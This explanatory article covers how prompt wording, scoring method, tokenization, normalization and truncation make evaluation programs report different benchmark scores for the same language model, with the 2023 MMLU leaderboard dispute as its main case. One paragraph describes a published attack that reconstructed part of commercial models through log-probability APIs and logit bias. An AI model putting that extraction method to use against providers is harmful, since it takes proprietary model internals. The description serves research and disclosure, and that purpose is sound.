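# Why different evaluation code gives the same language model different benchmark scores

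## How evaluation code turns a model's output into a score

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with reference answers that researchers use to compare models. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, the result is usually reported as a single percentage. A program called the evaluation code produces that percentage. It turns each question into text, sends the text to the model, determines what counts as the model's answer, marks it and averages the marks. Two versions of this code can give the same model very different scores. In 2023, *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many openly available models, reported that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% on a well-known benchmark under one program and 48.8% under another.

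### One question from start to finish

The benchmark in that case was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. One question is about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct answer is option A, "via protein transporters called GLUT4", and the wrong options include "via hexokinase".

In the data file, this item is a question, a list of four strings and a value that identifies the correct one. The file doesn't specify how to present the item to the model, so the evaluation code uses a template to turn it into a text prompt. The template typically gives the question, then each option on its own line after its letter, then the word "Answer:". For MMLU, the code usually puts five other questions with their correct answers in front, to show the model the format. Researchers call a prompt with solved examples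 few-shot and one without them zero-shot. The examples have to come from outside the test questions, or the prompt would reveal test answers.

Next, software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes these tokens and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary (32,000 tokens for the original LLaMA) comes next. The code uses these probabilities to get an answer to each question and marks that answer right or wrong. The score is the share of right answers.

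The score also depends on how the code handles requests that crash and replies it can't read. Suppose a model gets 72 of 100 questions right and ten requests crash. Code that counts crashes as wrong answers reports 72%, while code that drops the crashed questions reports 72 out of 90, or 80%. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular repositories of training and evaluation code and found none that reports the number of failed or skipped runs next to the headline score. In 31 of the entries assessed, the code dropped failures without showing how many, and in 11 it included serious failures in the score without reporting them.

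### Ranking given answers or reading written ones

Many benchmarks use multiple choice because free-form answers are hard to score automatically. Suppose a model sees the glucose question without the options and writes "GLUT4 carries it across the membrane". A biologist would accept this answer, but a program that searches for the exact words of option A would not. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, since revised) calls this the Key Problem. People can express the same idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested.

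Biderman and colleagues develop lm-evaluation-harness, a shared library of evaluation code for many benchmarks that began at the non-profit lab EleutherAI. They see no full solution to the Key Problem. Human experts can read the answers, but that is slow and expensive. Another language model can grade them, but its own errors then affect the score. The benchmark's designers can also narrow the question until a machine can check the answer, as in multiple choice.

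Once the options are fixed, the code can query the model without letting it write anything. It takes each option in turn and computes the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives this piece of text after the prompt. Call the prompt *x* and the answer *y*, and let the answer consist of *m* tokens, *y*₀ to *y*ₘ₋₁. Then

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

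The code scores each answer option by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. For example, if "via hexokinase" splits into three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.018 and a log-likelihood of about −4.0. The code repeats this for the other options and takes the one with the highest total as the model's answer.

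The code can score an answer *y* of *m* tokens in a single pass through the model. It joins the prompt and the answer, leaves off the final token and feeds in the rest. The model predicts the next token at every position, and the code reads the probabilities of the answer's tokens from the last *m* predictions. If the options are single letters, one pass covers all four, because "A", "B", "C" and "D" are all in the same list of next-token probabilities. The programmer chooses whether *y* is the letter or the full text of the answer, and whether to divide the sum of log-probabilities by the answer's length, since extra tokens can only lower the sum.

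*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes ranking as deterministic and computationally efficient, because the model generates no text. Ranking also works on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions and may ramble when they generate text. But it helps the model by comparing only the listed options. Hugging Face gives the example of a model whose most likely next word is "Zygote", which is not one of the options. The model still gets the point if it assigns the correct letter a higher probability than the other three.

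Alternatively, the code can have the model generate text. The code picks a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until it meets a stopping condition such as a length limit. It may always pick the most likely token, or it may sample one according to the probabilities, in which case two runs can differ. The code then applies a set of rules, called answer extraction, to find the final answer in the text.

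Extraction rules can miss a correct answer. In one task of the cybersecurity benchmark AthenaBench, the marking program reads only the final answer line, so a model that names the right technique earlier in its response gets no credit. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, tested three prompt styles on the same questions with the same extraction rule. Across ten models, the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst prompt styles had a median of 7 percentage points and reached 40. The gap can't be attributed entirely to the extraction rule, because changing the prompt also changes what the model writes.

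The same audit compared ranking with written answers on a benchmark called RedSage-Bench. Google's Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the code ranked the options and 45.7% when the model had to write its answer. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% with ranking and 85.9% with written answers. Gemma-4 therefore leads by 27 points under the first method and trails by 40 under the second, and the final table might not show which method was used.

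### Why many commercial models allow only written answers

Evaluators can use either method on a model that runs on their own computers. Companies mostly offer commercial models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send requests to the company's servers. Many APIs return the text but not the probabilities.

Anthropic lets programs written for OpenAI's interface call its Claude models through a compatibility layer. The layer's documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists requests for log-probabilities as "Ignored" and the matching response field as "Always empty". Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, lists log-probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Support can vary even within one company. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote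 an error message rejecting requests for log-probabilities from reasoning models in the GPT-5 series, but one user still got some back from GPT-5.1.

Some APIs return only the most likely next tokens. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, could obtain the top 20 from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The answer letters were consistently among them, so they could be ranked, but full answer texts could not, because their tokens may fall far outside the top 20.

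One known reason for withholding log-probabilities is that they reveal details of the model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the last step of a language model's computation, which multiplies an internal list of a few thousand numbers by a large matrix to get one score per vocabulary token. The list of scores can therefore vary in only a few thousand independent directions, however long it is. Somebody who collects enough of these lists can count the directions and reconstruct the matrix, up to a linear transformation. The APIs returned only the top few log-probabilities, but they also let customers raise the score of chosen tokens, so the researchers could move any token into the top few. For under $20, they extracted the entire matrix of two older OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack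 harder.

Ranking also needs an interface that continues raw text and reports probabilities, but many hosted models accept only chat messages and return only a reply. According to *API Model Backend*, a page of LM Evaluation Harness' documentation, log-likelihood and multiple-choice tasks such as MMLU don't run on chat interfaces.

Evaluators have dealt with this in several ways, none very satisfying. The cybersecurity audit left GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of its ranking comparison. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher-level mathematics, ranks options for models with public weights and reads written answers for closed ones. This gives every model a score, but given what happened to Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6, a gap between an open and a closed model might partly reflect the difference in method. Evaluators can also simply trust the developer's own figure, as Biderman and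 colleagues point out.

### What an implementation difference is not

An implementation difference is a difference between two evaluation programs that are supposed to run the same benchmark. People easily confuse its effects with other reasons to distrust a score, which require different remedies.

Marking the same outputs under different rules isolates the effect of marking. Masters and colleagues did this with saved outputs from several benchmarks. On τ-bench, a test of tool use, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places. Luck can't explain changes like this, because the models produced no new outputs. The largest change was on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where the pass rate fell 20.9 points, from 34.2% to 13.3%, under a different definition of a pass. A reader who sees only "MLE-Bench: 34.2%" can't tell which definition was used.

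Benchmark scores can vary between runs even when the code stays the same. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one unchanged configuration of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks, 23 times. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of the spread came from the system under test, which took different steps each time, and some from the grader, a language model that wrote new marking criteria on every run. Averaging over more runs would reduce this noise, but it would not remove a consistent difference between two evaluation programs.

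The number of questions also affects how precise a score is. HumanEval, a popular programming benchmark, has 164 problems. If a model solves about half of them, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or 3.9 points, which makes a 95% margin of nearly 8 points either way. Larger benchmarks have smaller margins. Biderman and colleagues report margins of under one point on MMLU and of two to three points on the Challenge portion of ARC, a set of school science questions. These margins estimate how far the score might move with new questions of the same kind, not with a different evaluation program. LLaMA-65B's 15-point gap between two programs on MMLU is many times larger than the margin, and both programs used the same questions.

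Agreement between programs also doesn't show that a benchmark is valid, meaning that it measures the ability people care about. Two programs could give a model identical scores on a test of exam knowledge that has little bearing on how the model performs at work. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which models that looked less biased on bias benchmarks amplified biases in practical settings such as medicine, a problem that better agreement between programs would not have revealed.

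*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) looks at the software that runs the model, which sits underneath the evaluation code. Software packages for this can differ in how they format chat messages, split text into tokens or set the sampling, so two teams with identical evaluation code may still get different scores. In practice this looks just like a difference in how the benchmark was implemented, and a team that compares only the evaluation scripts will miss it.

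### Why one benchmark ends up with several programs

Benchmarks often have no official program for evaluating today's models. Many popular ones date from a time when researchers trained a model on a benchmark's own training questions and then tested it on the rest, with a fixed list of permitted labels. Researchers did not write prompts then, so the original publications contain none. Biderman and colleagues name ARC, HellaSwag (common-sense sentence completion) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) among the benchmarks that others later adapted to models that continue text. Without a reference version, each team had to choose its own prompt and scoring method.

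Much of the shared practice comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, which described most of its evaluation setup but was released without code. Biderman and colleagues note that the paper details the ranking method only in an appendix, which lacks several tweaks that later researchers introduced and that are now standard. They compare the way benchmarks pass between teams to a game of telephone. One team releases a benchmark, a second rewrites it to fit its own software, a third follows the second team's description, and details get lost along the way. Researchers often write only that they follow the setup of an earlier paper, which may also lack published code or a full description.

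Reimplementing a benchmark correctly is also harder than it looks, because a few questions can differ in format from the rest. Nearly every question in ARC has four options, but one has five, and code that assumes four will mishandle it. Three of HumanEval's problems lack the example tests that all the others have. A team that reports results on twenty benchmarks has to find such exceptions in each one.

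Some teams have a good reason to write their own evaluation code. For *dQwen3.5* (2026), which introduces a family of language models, the researchers wanted to test every competing model under one fixed setting instead of each developer's preferred one. They checked their code against the developers' published scores on 18 evaluations. The median difference was about two points, but two programming results differed by roughly 13. Dream-7B, for example, had a published HumanEval score of 57.9% but scored 44.5% in this test. The researchers attributed the large gaps to the developers' own scripts, which generate or clean up the model's code differently. Neither score is exactly a mistake, since the published one measures Dream-7B with settings chosen for it and the new one measures it with the same settings as every other model.

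By 2023, at least three different programs for evaluating models on MMLU were in wide use, even though it was designed for prompted models and the Berkeley team that created it published evaluation code.

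## The prompt and the scored answer: the 2023 MMLU dispute and later tests

The differences between these programs became public through the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face used lm-evaluation-harness to rank openly available models. In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. *LLaMA* (2023) reports 63.4% for LLaMA-65B, the largest of four models (the number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters). LLaMA-65B scored 48.8% on the leaderboard, behind Falcon-40B, a smaller model from Abu Dhabi.

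The paper did little to explain the gap. Its section on MMLU mentions five-shot prompts with the benchmark's own examples, but gives neither the prompt nor the rule for deciding which answer the model chose. The person who implemented the test for Meta later posted the prompt in *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum. Hugging Face also consulted the LLaMA team and found that the team had adapted Berkeley's original MMLU code.

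### Three programs on the same questions

Hugging Face then ran eight models through the original code, the harness and HELM, an evaluation library from Stanford University. All three programs showed each model five solved examples and then the test question with its lettered options, but the wording differed slightly. The original code began with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about the subject and did not label the question. HELM kept that line and put "Question:" before the question. The harness left out the opening line, used the "Question:" label and added "Choices:" above the options.

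The programs differed more in what they scored. For the question about glucose and muscle cells, where option A is correct, they worked like this:

- The original code compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the highest.
- HELM takes the text the model would actually produce, and gives a point only if that is "A".
- The harness computed the log-likelihood of each full answer, such as "via protein transporters called GLUT4", and took the highest.

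These are some of the resulting MMLU scores, in percent:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (old version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 6 to 8 points under the original code and HELM, and trails it by 4 under the harness.

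The original code and HELM give scores within 1.3 points of each other for seven of the eight models. Their scoring rules can disagree on a question only when the model's most likely next token isn't one of the four letters, which should be rare after five examples that each end in a letter. If the prompts were identical, HELM could never give the higher score, because a correct letter that is more likely than every other token is also more likely than the other three letters. Yet HELM gave the higher score for five of the eight models, by 2.4 points for Falcon-7B. Something besides the scoring rule must therefore have affected the scores, perhaps the wording or the order of the five examples. Hugging Face noted that these could vary but did not investigate.

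The weakest models scored higher under the harness. GPT-NeoX-20B, Falcon-7B and a third small model gained 7 to 10 points over the original code, which had put them close to the 25% expected from guessing. To answer with a letter, a model has to match the right answer to its label. A weak model may fail to do this even when it has learned something about the answer, and its choice of letter then doesn't measure what it has learned. Scoring the text of the answer removes this step. The change mostly hurts strong models, which match answers to labels well, because the probability of a text also depends on its length and on how ordinary its wording is.

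### Checking the published score and the old code

Hugging Face gives LLaMA-65B's published score as 63.7%, but that is the HELM result. The LLaMA paper reports 63.4%. The difference is trivial. The original code reproduces the paper's scores for all four LLaMA models to within 0.6 points.

*LLaMA* lists GPT-NeoX-20B, an older EleutherAI model, at 33.6%, which is close to the harness result (33.3%) and far from the original code's 26.2%. Meta probably took the number from an earlier publication, since GPT-NeoX's developers had scored full answers when they released the model. If so, the paper's table mixes two scoring methods. LLaMA-7B leads GPT-NeoX-20B by 1.5 points in that table, but by 9 points when both are scored with the original code.

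Accounts of what the old harness code scored also conflict. Hugging Face says it scored the letter together with the text, as in "C. The second pharyngeal arch". Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the harness, say earlier versions scored the text alone. In *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, a participant writing on behalf of the harness gives an example in which the target was "4", the text of option B, not the letter "B".

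The maintainers' version is probably right, and it also fits the scores better. If the code had included the letter, the text after it would have repeated a line already in the prompt. Strong models predict such repetition with high confidence, so the text would have added little and the ranking would mostly have followed the letters. LLaMA-65B's score should then have stayed much closer to 63.6%.

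### The repair

Contributors rewrote the harness's MMLU task to compare letters, as the original code did, and fixed a fault in how the harness split text into tokens. Users reported that the fault affected only LLaMA-based models. With the new MMLU task, LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%, matching the paper, but LLaMA-7B scored 32.2%, below the published 35.1%. In another forum thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported 63.7% for LLaMA-65B on the updated code. Hugging Face re-ran the models and corrected the leaderboard.

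The tokenization fault makes the 15-point gap harder to interpret, because comparing the three programs can't separate the fault's effect from the scoring rule's. The same user estimated that the newer code raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average, and attributed this to the tokenization fix. If the fault alone lowered LLaMA-65B's score by five points, fixing it would have put the model slightly ahead of Falcon-40B even under the old scoring rule.

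The choice of code mattered even though the harness ran the same code on all eight models. Compared with the original code, it lowered one model's score by 15 points and raised another's by nearly 10. Some people on the forum thought the choice didn't matter much, because every model on the leaderboard got the same prompt and the ranking would hold. The participant writing for the harness agreed that it shouldn't matter, but added that "if it does matter that's a condemnation of our eval benchmarks".

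### A controlled test of cloze and letter scoring

Biderman and colleagues later ran a better-controlled experiment. They used a single version of the harness, with no solved examples in the prompt, and edited only the two lines of a configuration file that set the prompt and list the strings to score.

On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the school science benchmark, they compared two formats that researchers actually use. In cloze scoring, which goes back to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, the model sees only the question, and the code compares the log-likelihoods of the answer texts. In letter scoring, the model sees the lettered options and the code compares the letters. On MMLU the model saw the options in both conditions, and the code scored either the letters or the full answer texts, as the old harness had done. The scores are again in percent:

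| Model | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Challenge, letters | MMLU, answer texts | MMLU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 | 48.3 | 58.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5 | 42.8 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 | 29.1 | 25.4 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 | 27.6 | 24.5 |

The MMLU columns isolate the effect of the scored answer because the prompt stays the same. Mistral-7B gains 10 points when the code scores letters, while Falcon-7B loses nearly 4 and falls to the level of guessing. The 2023 scores showed the same pattern, but the prompt wording also differed in that comparison. The ARC changes are larger, but both the prompt and the scored string changed, so Mistral-7B's 22-point gain can't be attributed to either one alone.

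Biderman and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompt affects model rankings as well as scores. Their own table only weakly supports the claim about rankings. The five models rank in the same order on MMLU under both methods, and on ARC only the bottom two swap places, by less than the margin of error. The gaps between models do change. Mistral-7B leads Llama-2-7B by about 7 points with cloze scoring and by 30 with letters.

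Comparing scores across the columns is much more misleading. Mixtral-8x7B beats Mistral-7B, a smaller model from the same company, under either format, but Mixtral's cloze score is almost 16 points below Mistral-7B's letter score. Readers of technical reports could easily have compared scores this way. Biderman and colleagues found that letter scoring gave ARC results consistent with the published ones for Mixtral and Llama-2-70B, while cloze scoring did not. As far as they know, the models' technical reports never mention the choice of format.

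### Which format is right

On ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% with cloze scoring and 26.5% with letter scoring. The cloze score shows that the model had learned some of the material. Biderman and colleagues looked through its outputs and attributed the chance-level scores to a failure to follow the format. They point out that if the GPT-3 paper had made letter scoring the standard, researchers might have decided that GPT-NeoX's training data was worthless and spent a long time debugging the wrong thing.

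Cloze scoring has the opposite weakness. The model isn't shown the options, so it can't compare them, and a question that begins "Which of the following" hardly makes sense without them. A capable model can therefore look much worse than it is, as Mistral-7B does in the table.

Letter scoring suits models that can use the answer labels, while cloze scoring suits small models and models early in training, which can't yet do so. The old harness's mixed format, which shows the options and then scores the full answer, is harder to defend. In *MMLU evaluation setting*, jordane95 asked the Hugging Face team behind the FineWeb dataset about this format, and the team replied that they had tried it and that it generally did worse than either of the others.

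Hugging Face also considered choosing the program with the highest average score, to bring out as much of the models' ability as possible. Across its eight models, the two letter-based programs average 42% to 43% and the harness averages 40%. This ranking depends on which models are included, and with only weak models the harness would have had the highest average.

The confusion also continued after the fix. In *MMLU doesn't match on lm-evaluation-harness*, the user yixinsong reported that a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face got different MMLU scores in two libraries. The model's developers explained that they had used cloze scoring, while the harness scored answer letters.

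### Three libraries and six rankings

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether current libraries give more consistent scores. They ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect, a library from the UK AI Security Institute. The nominal settings were the same in each, with 300 questions and no solved examples. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the model scored 46.0% in the harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect. The harness version they used had no BBQ task.

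Each library drew its own 300 questions, so some of the gap could be due to chance. For two independent random samples of this size, chance would account for a difference of roughly 8 points on TruthfulQA and 6 on BBQ, far less than the 21.7 and 22.7 points observed. The rest comes from differences between the libraries, but the experiment can't isolate which ones, because the prompts, chat formatting and scored answers all differed.

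Even the description of the scored answers is uncertain. Li and colleagues write that HELM's "multiple choice joint" method ranks the likelihoods of joined texts. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), which accompanies a later leaderboard, describes a method of that name in which the model writes the answer's letter.

The larger part of the study looked at rankings. Li and colleagues wrote a single program and used it to test three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5. They varied four settings:

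- the prompt template (four versions);
- the number of solved examples (zero, three or five);
- the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token (three levels);
- the scoring method (written answers or log-likelihood ranking).

Ranking involves no random choice of tokens, so it needs only one temperature setting. That leaves 48 combinations for most benchmarks. For any two models A and B, the researchers then computed

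$$\rho = \frac{\min(N_+, N_-)}{|C|}$$

where *N*₊ is the number of combinations in which A scores higher, *N*₋ the number in which B does, and |*C*| the total. A value of 0 means that one of the models never comes out ahead, and 0.5 means an even split. On TruthfulQA, the least stable pair reached 0.479, or 23 of 48 combinations. Much of this came from switching the scoring method. Among the 12 combinations that used ranking, all three models kept the same order throughout. Among those that used written answers, the highest value was 0.361. For Qwen2.5 on TruthfulQA, changing only the scoring method moved the score by up to 46.8 points.

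On XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, the settings could produce all six possible orderings of the three models, so an evaluator could have chosen settings that put any of them first. One of the six orderings appears only at the highest temperature, 0.7. The count includes every difference between models, however small. The test used 295 questions, so some of the rarer orderings may depend on differences that another set of questions would reverse.

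The models in this part of the study ran with weights compressed to four bits to fit on consumer hardware. The compression seems to have little effect on the ordering. When the researchers repeated 18 comparisons with uncompressed weights, 17 gave the same order, though individual scores moved by as much as 20.7 points.

Model size may matter more, though its effect differed between benchmarks in a small follow-up with four combinations per benchmark. On XSTest, which had the most striking result, the range of scores shrank from 35 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 7 points for the 32-billion-parameter version, and Yi showed the same trend. On TruthfulQA, the range grew with model size for both families, reaching 63 points for the larger Qwen2.5.

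### What changes with reasoning models

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found much smaller differences with a newer kind of model. It tested gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Popular evaluation programs each use their own prompt for this benchmark, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. With different prompts and temperatures, gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same code varied by about as much. Developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores also match independent runs.

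With 198 questions and a score of about 77%, the margin of error is nearly 6 points either way, so the test could easily miss a real effect of 3 or 4 points. An effect as large as the 22 points for Mistral-7B on ARC would have been obvious. The result is therefore good evidence that prompt wording has no large effect on this model's score on this benchmark. Epoch AI considers small effects typical of modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks. This may be because a model that works through the problem first depends less on the exact words just before its answer.

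But the experiment varied the wording and the temperature, and did not compare written answers with log-likelihood ranking. Ranking is a poor fit for reasoning models because it uses the probabilities immediately after the prompt, before the model has reasoned. The choice of method can still greatly affect recent models' scores, as it did for Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4 in the cybersecurity audit.

On newer benchmarks that test a model as an agent, the evaluation code also includes a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its commands. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold alone changes scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

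## Tokenization, whitespace, normalization, truncation and averaging

Two programs can use the same prompt and score the same answers but still report different results, because they split text into tokens, compare answers of different lengths, truncate long text or average scores differently. Papers often don't describe these steps. The differences can change a score by a point or two, but in late 2023 two such details contributed to most models on the Open LLM Leaderboard scoring below 10 out of 100 on a reading test.

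### Where the space goes

MMLU prompts usually end with "Answer:", and the expected continuation is a space and a letter. The programmer can put the space at the end of the prompt ("Answer: " plus "D") or at the start of the answer ("Answer:" plus " D"). The text is the same either way, but the tokens can differ because many tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) attach a space to the word after it. In Meta's Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423, and the model assigns each a separate probability.

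A tokenizer given "Answer: D" as one string attaches the space to the letter, so the letter mostly appeared in training as " D". If the prompt ends in a space, the model gets a separate space token in an unusual place, and the code looks up "D" instead of " D".

*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured the difference on 15 models. On MMLU without solved examples, every model scored higher with the space attached to the letter. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points, and 13 of the 15 were statistically significant. The largest gain on any benchmark was over 11 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag.

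The choice also changed which model came first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, and trailed it 82.6% to 83.2% with the space in the answer. Both leads are less than one percentage point, so the swap mostly shows that the two models are nearly tied.

When the researchers labelled the options with numbers, the difference disappeared. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits " 1" into a space and a digit, so both versions produce the same tokens. This is good evidence that tokenization causes the effect. The difference also shrank to half a point and was no longer significant when Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering.

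Both conventions are in use, and *Mind the Gap* found that Lighteval, Hugging Face's evaluation library, handles the space differently across datasets. In lm-evaluation-harness, according to Biderman and colleagues, the prompts have no trailing space, and if a user adds one, the code moves it to the answer. The code then tokenizes the prompt and answer as one string, tokenizes the prompt alone to count its tokens, and treats the remaining tokens as the answer. This split can be wrong if the end of the prompt and the start of the answer merge into one token, but a space between them usually prevents that.

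### The LLaMA tokenizer fault

In early 2023 the harness still tokenized the prompt and the answer separately and joined the two lists of tokens. The user who reported the fault in *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* linked it to how the code encoded the two parts, but could not explain why it affected only LLaMA models.

In *Tokenization*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user split a text in two before passing it to LLaMA-7B's tokenizer. An extra token, number 29871, which stands for a lone space, appeared at the start of the second piece. The likely reason is that LLaMA's tokenizer adds a space to the start of every text it receives. *I blame the tokenizer* (2024) notes the same behavior in Llama 2.

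In the harness, an answer such as " via hexokinase" already began with a space, and LLaMA's tokenizer added another. The model then had to predict the answer after a doubled space, which it would rarely have seen there in training. Every option began with the same extra token after the same prompt, so that token's own probability lowered every total by the same amount and did little harm to the ranking. Tokenizing the prompt and answer together avoids the doubled space, because the tokenizer adds its space only once, at the very beginning.

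Li and colleagues found a related bug in their own program, which could insert the start-of-text marker twice for Mistral and Yi. They thought this didn't affect the ranking of options because it penalized each one equally. That may be slightly optimistic, since a doubled marker also changes the text the model conditions on.

### Comparing short and long answers

Adding up log-probabilities favors short answers. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes four ways to score an answer *a* after a prompt *x*:

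$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{raw} &= \log P(a \mid x) \\
\text{per-token} &= \log P(a \mid x) \,/\, m \\
\text{per-byte} &= \log P(a \mid x) \,/\, b \\
\text{mutual-information} &= \log P(a \mid x) - \log P(a)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *m* is the answer's length in tokens and *b* is its length in bytes (an English letter takes one byte). *P*(*a*) is the probability of the answer without the question. The code estimates it by giving the model an empty prompt or just "Answer:". This requires an extra pass through the model.

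Suppose a question has two options. Answer A is one token and five bytes long, and its log-likelihood is −4 with the question and −5 without it. Answer B is three tokens and six bytes long, and its log-likelihood is −6 with the question and −10 without it.

| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −4 | −6 | A |
| Per-token | −4 / 1 = −4 | −6 / 3 = −2 | B |
| Per-byte | −4 / 5 = −0.8 | −6 / 6 = −1 | A |
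| Mutual-information | −4 − (−5) = 1 | −6 − (−10) = 4 | B |

The model's outputs are the same in every row. Per-token scoring helps B because the tokenizer happens to split it into three pieces, and the later pieces of a long word are often easy to predict from the first. Mutual-information scoring helps B because the question makes B about 55 times more likely but A less than three times more likely. This method corrects for the fact that a phrase can score highest under raw scoring just because it is common.

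OpenAI used per-token scoring for most GPT-3 results but mutual-information scoring for ARC and two other benchmarks. According to EleutherAI, the only reason given for the exception was that it improved performance. The harness reports the raw result as "acc" and the per-byte result as "acc_norm". It leaves out per-token scoring because two models could give every text the same probability and still score differently if their tokenizers split the text differently. GPT-3's published ARC score and a harness ARC score are therefore calculated differently, even though both use cloze scoring.

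Letter scoring mostly avoids this problem. The four letters normally have the same number of tokens and bytes, so dividing by length can't change their ranking. Mutual-information scoring can still change it if the model favors one letter regardless of the question.

### Prompts that are too long

A model can take in only a limited number of tokens, called its context length. Five solved examples and a long question may exceed this limit, in which case the code has to cut some of the text. In *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, the person who implemented MMLU for the LLaMA paper said that some prompts lost text on the left, so scores could vary with the context length. Cutting on the left removes the earliest examples, but cutting on the right is much worse because it removes the question.

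In an early version of the program behind *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues had set a limit of 2,048 tokens, and the tokenizer cut text from the right by default. With long few-shot prompts, this removed the test question and the cue to answer it, and the program gave no warning. After they switched to cutting from the left, the average running time per configuration rose from about 180 to 430 seconds because the model was now processing the full prompts.

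They fixed seven other bugs at the same time and compared all 612 scores before and after. One score moved by 51 points, but the average rose by only about 1.5 points with three or five solved examples and fell by 1.2 with none. Fixes other than the truncation one must have mattered too, because prompts without examples would rarely have reached the limit, yet one of those scores moved by 40 points. The ranking results described earlier come from the corrected program.

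### Answers that stop too early or too late

When a model writes its answer, the code needs a rule for when to stop. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a 2023 post on the benchmark DROP, describes a case where this went badly wrong. DROP asks questions about a paragraph that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Its main score, F1, measures how well the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the reference answer, combining precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the model gave). Soon after DROP joined the leaderboard, Hugging Face noticed that most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on all the other benchmarks.

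The code stopped the model at the first full stop, so an answer of "12.25" was cut to "12". Of five models examined more closely, none got any decimal answer right. Whole-number answers ran too long instead. Having seen solved examples in the prompt, a good model would write the answer, skip a line and start making up the next passage, and the code didn't stop it until the end of a sentence. In a Hugging Face discussion thread, *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user showed that Mistral 7B had correctly answered the first question with "10" and then written about a New Orleans Hornets season.

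The number parser made this worse. Before comparing answers, the code converts numbers to a standard form, so that "10" becomes "10.0". It splits the text at spaces and hyphens, but not at line breaks. In Hugging Face's example, the model's "10" was followed by a blank line and the word "Passage:", so the code treated all of this as one piece of non-numeric text and didn't convert it. A later step separated the words, but by then the reference was "10.0" and the model's answer was still "10", so the correct answer scored zero.

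Fixing the parser alone would not have helped much. The model's text in that example has seven distinct words, and only the number is in the reference. If the number had matched, precision would have been 1/7 and recall 1, for an F1 of 0.25.

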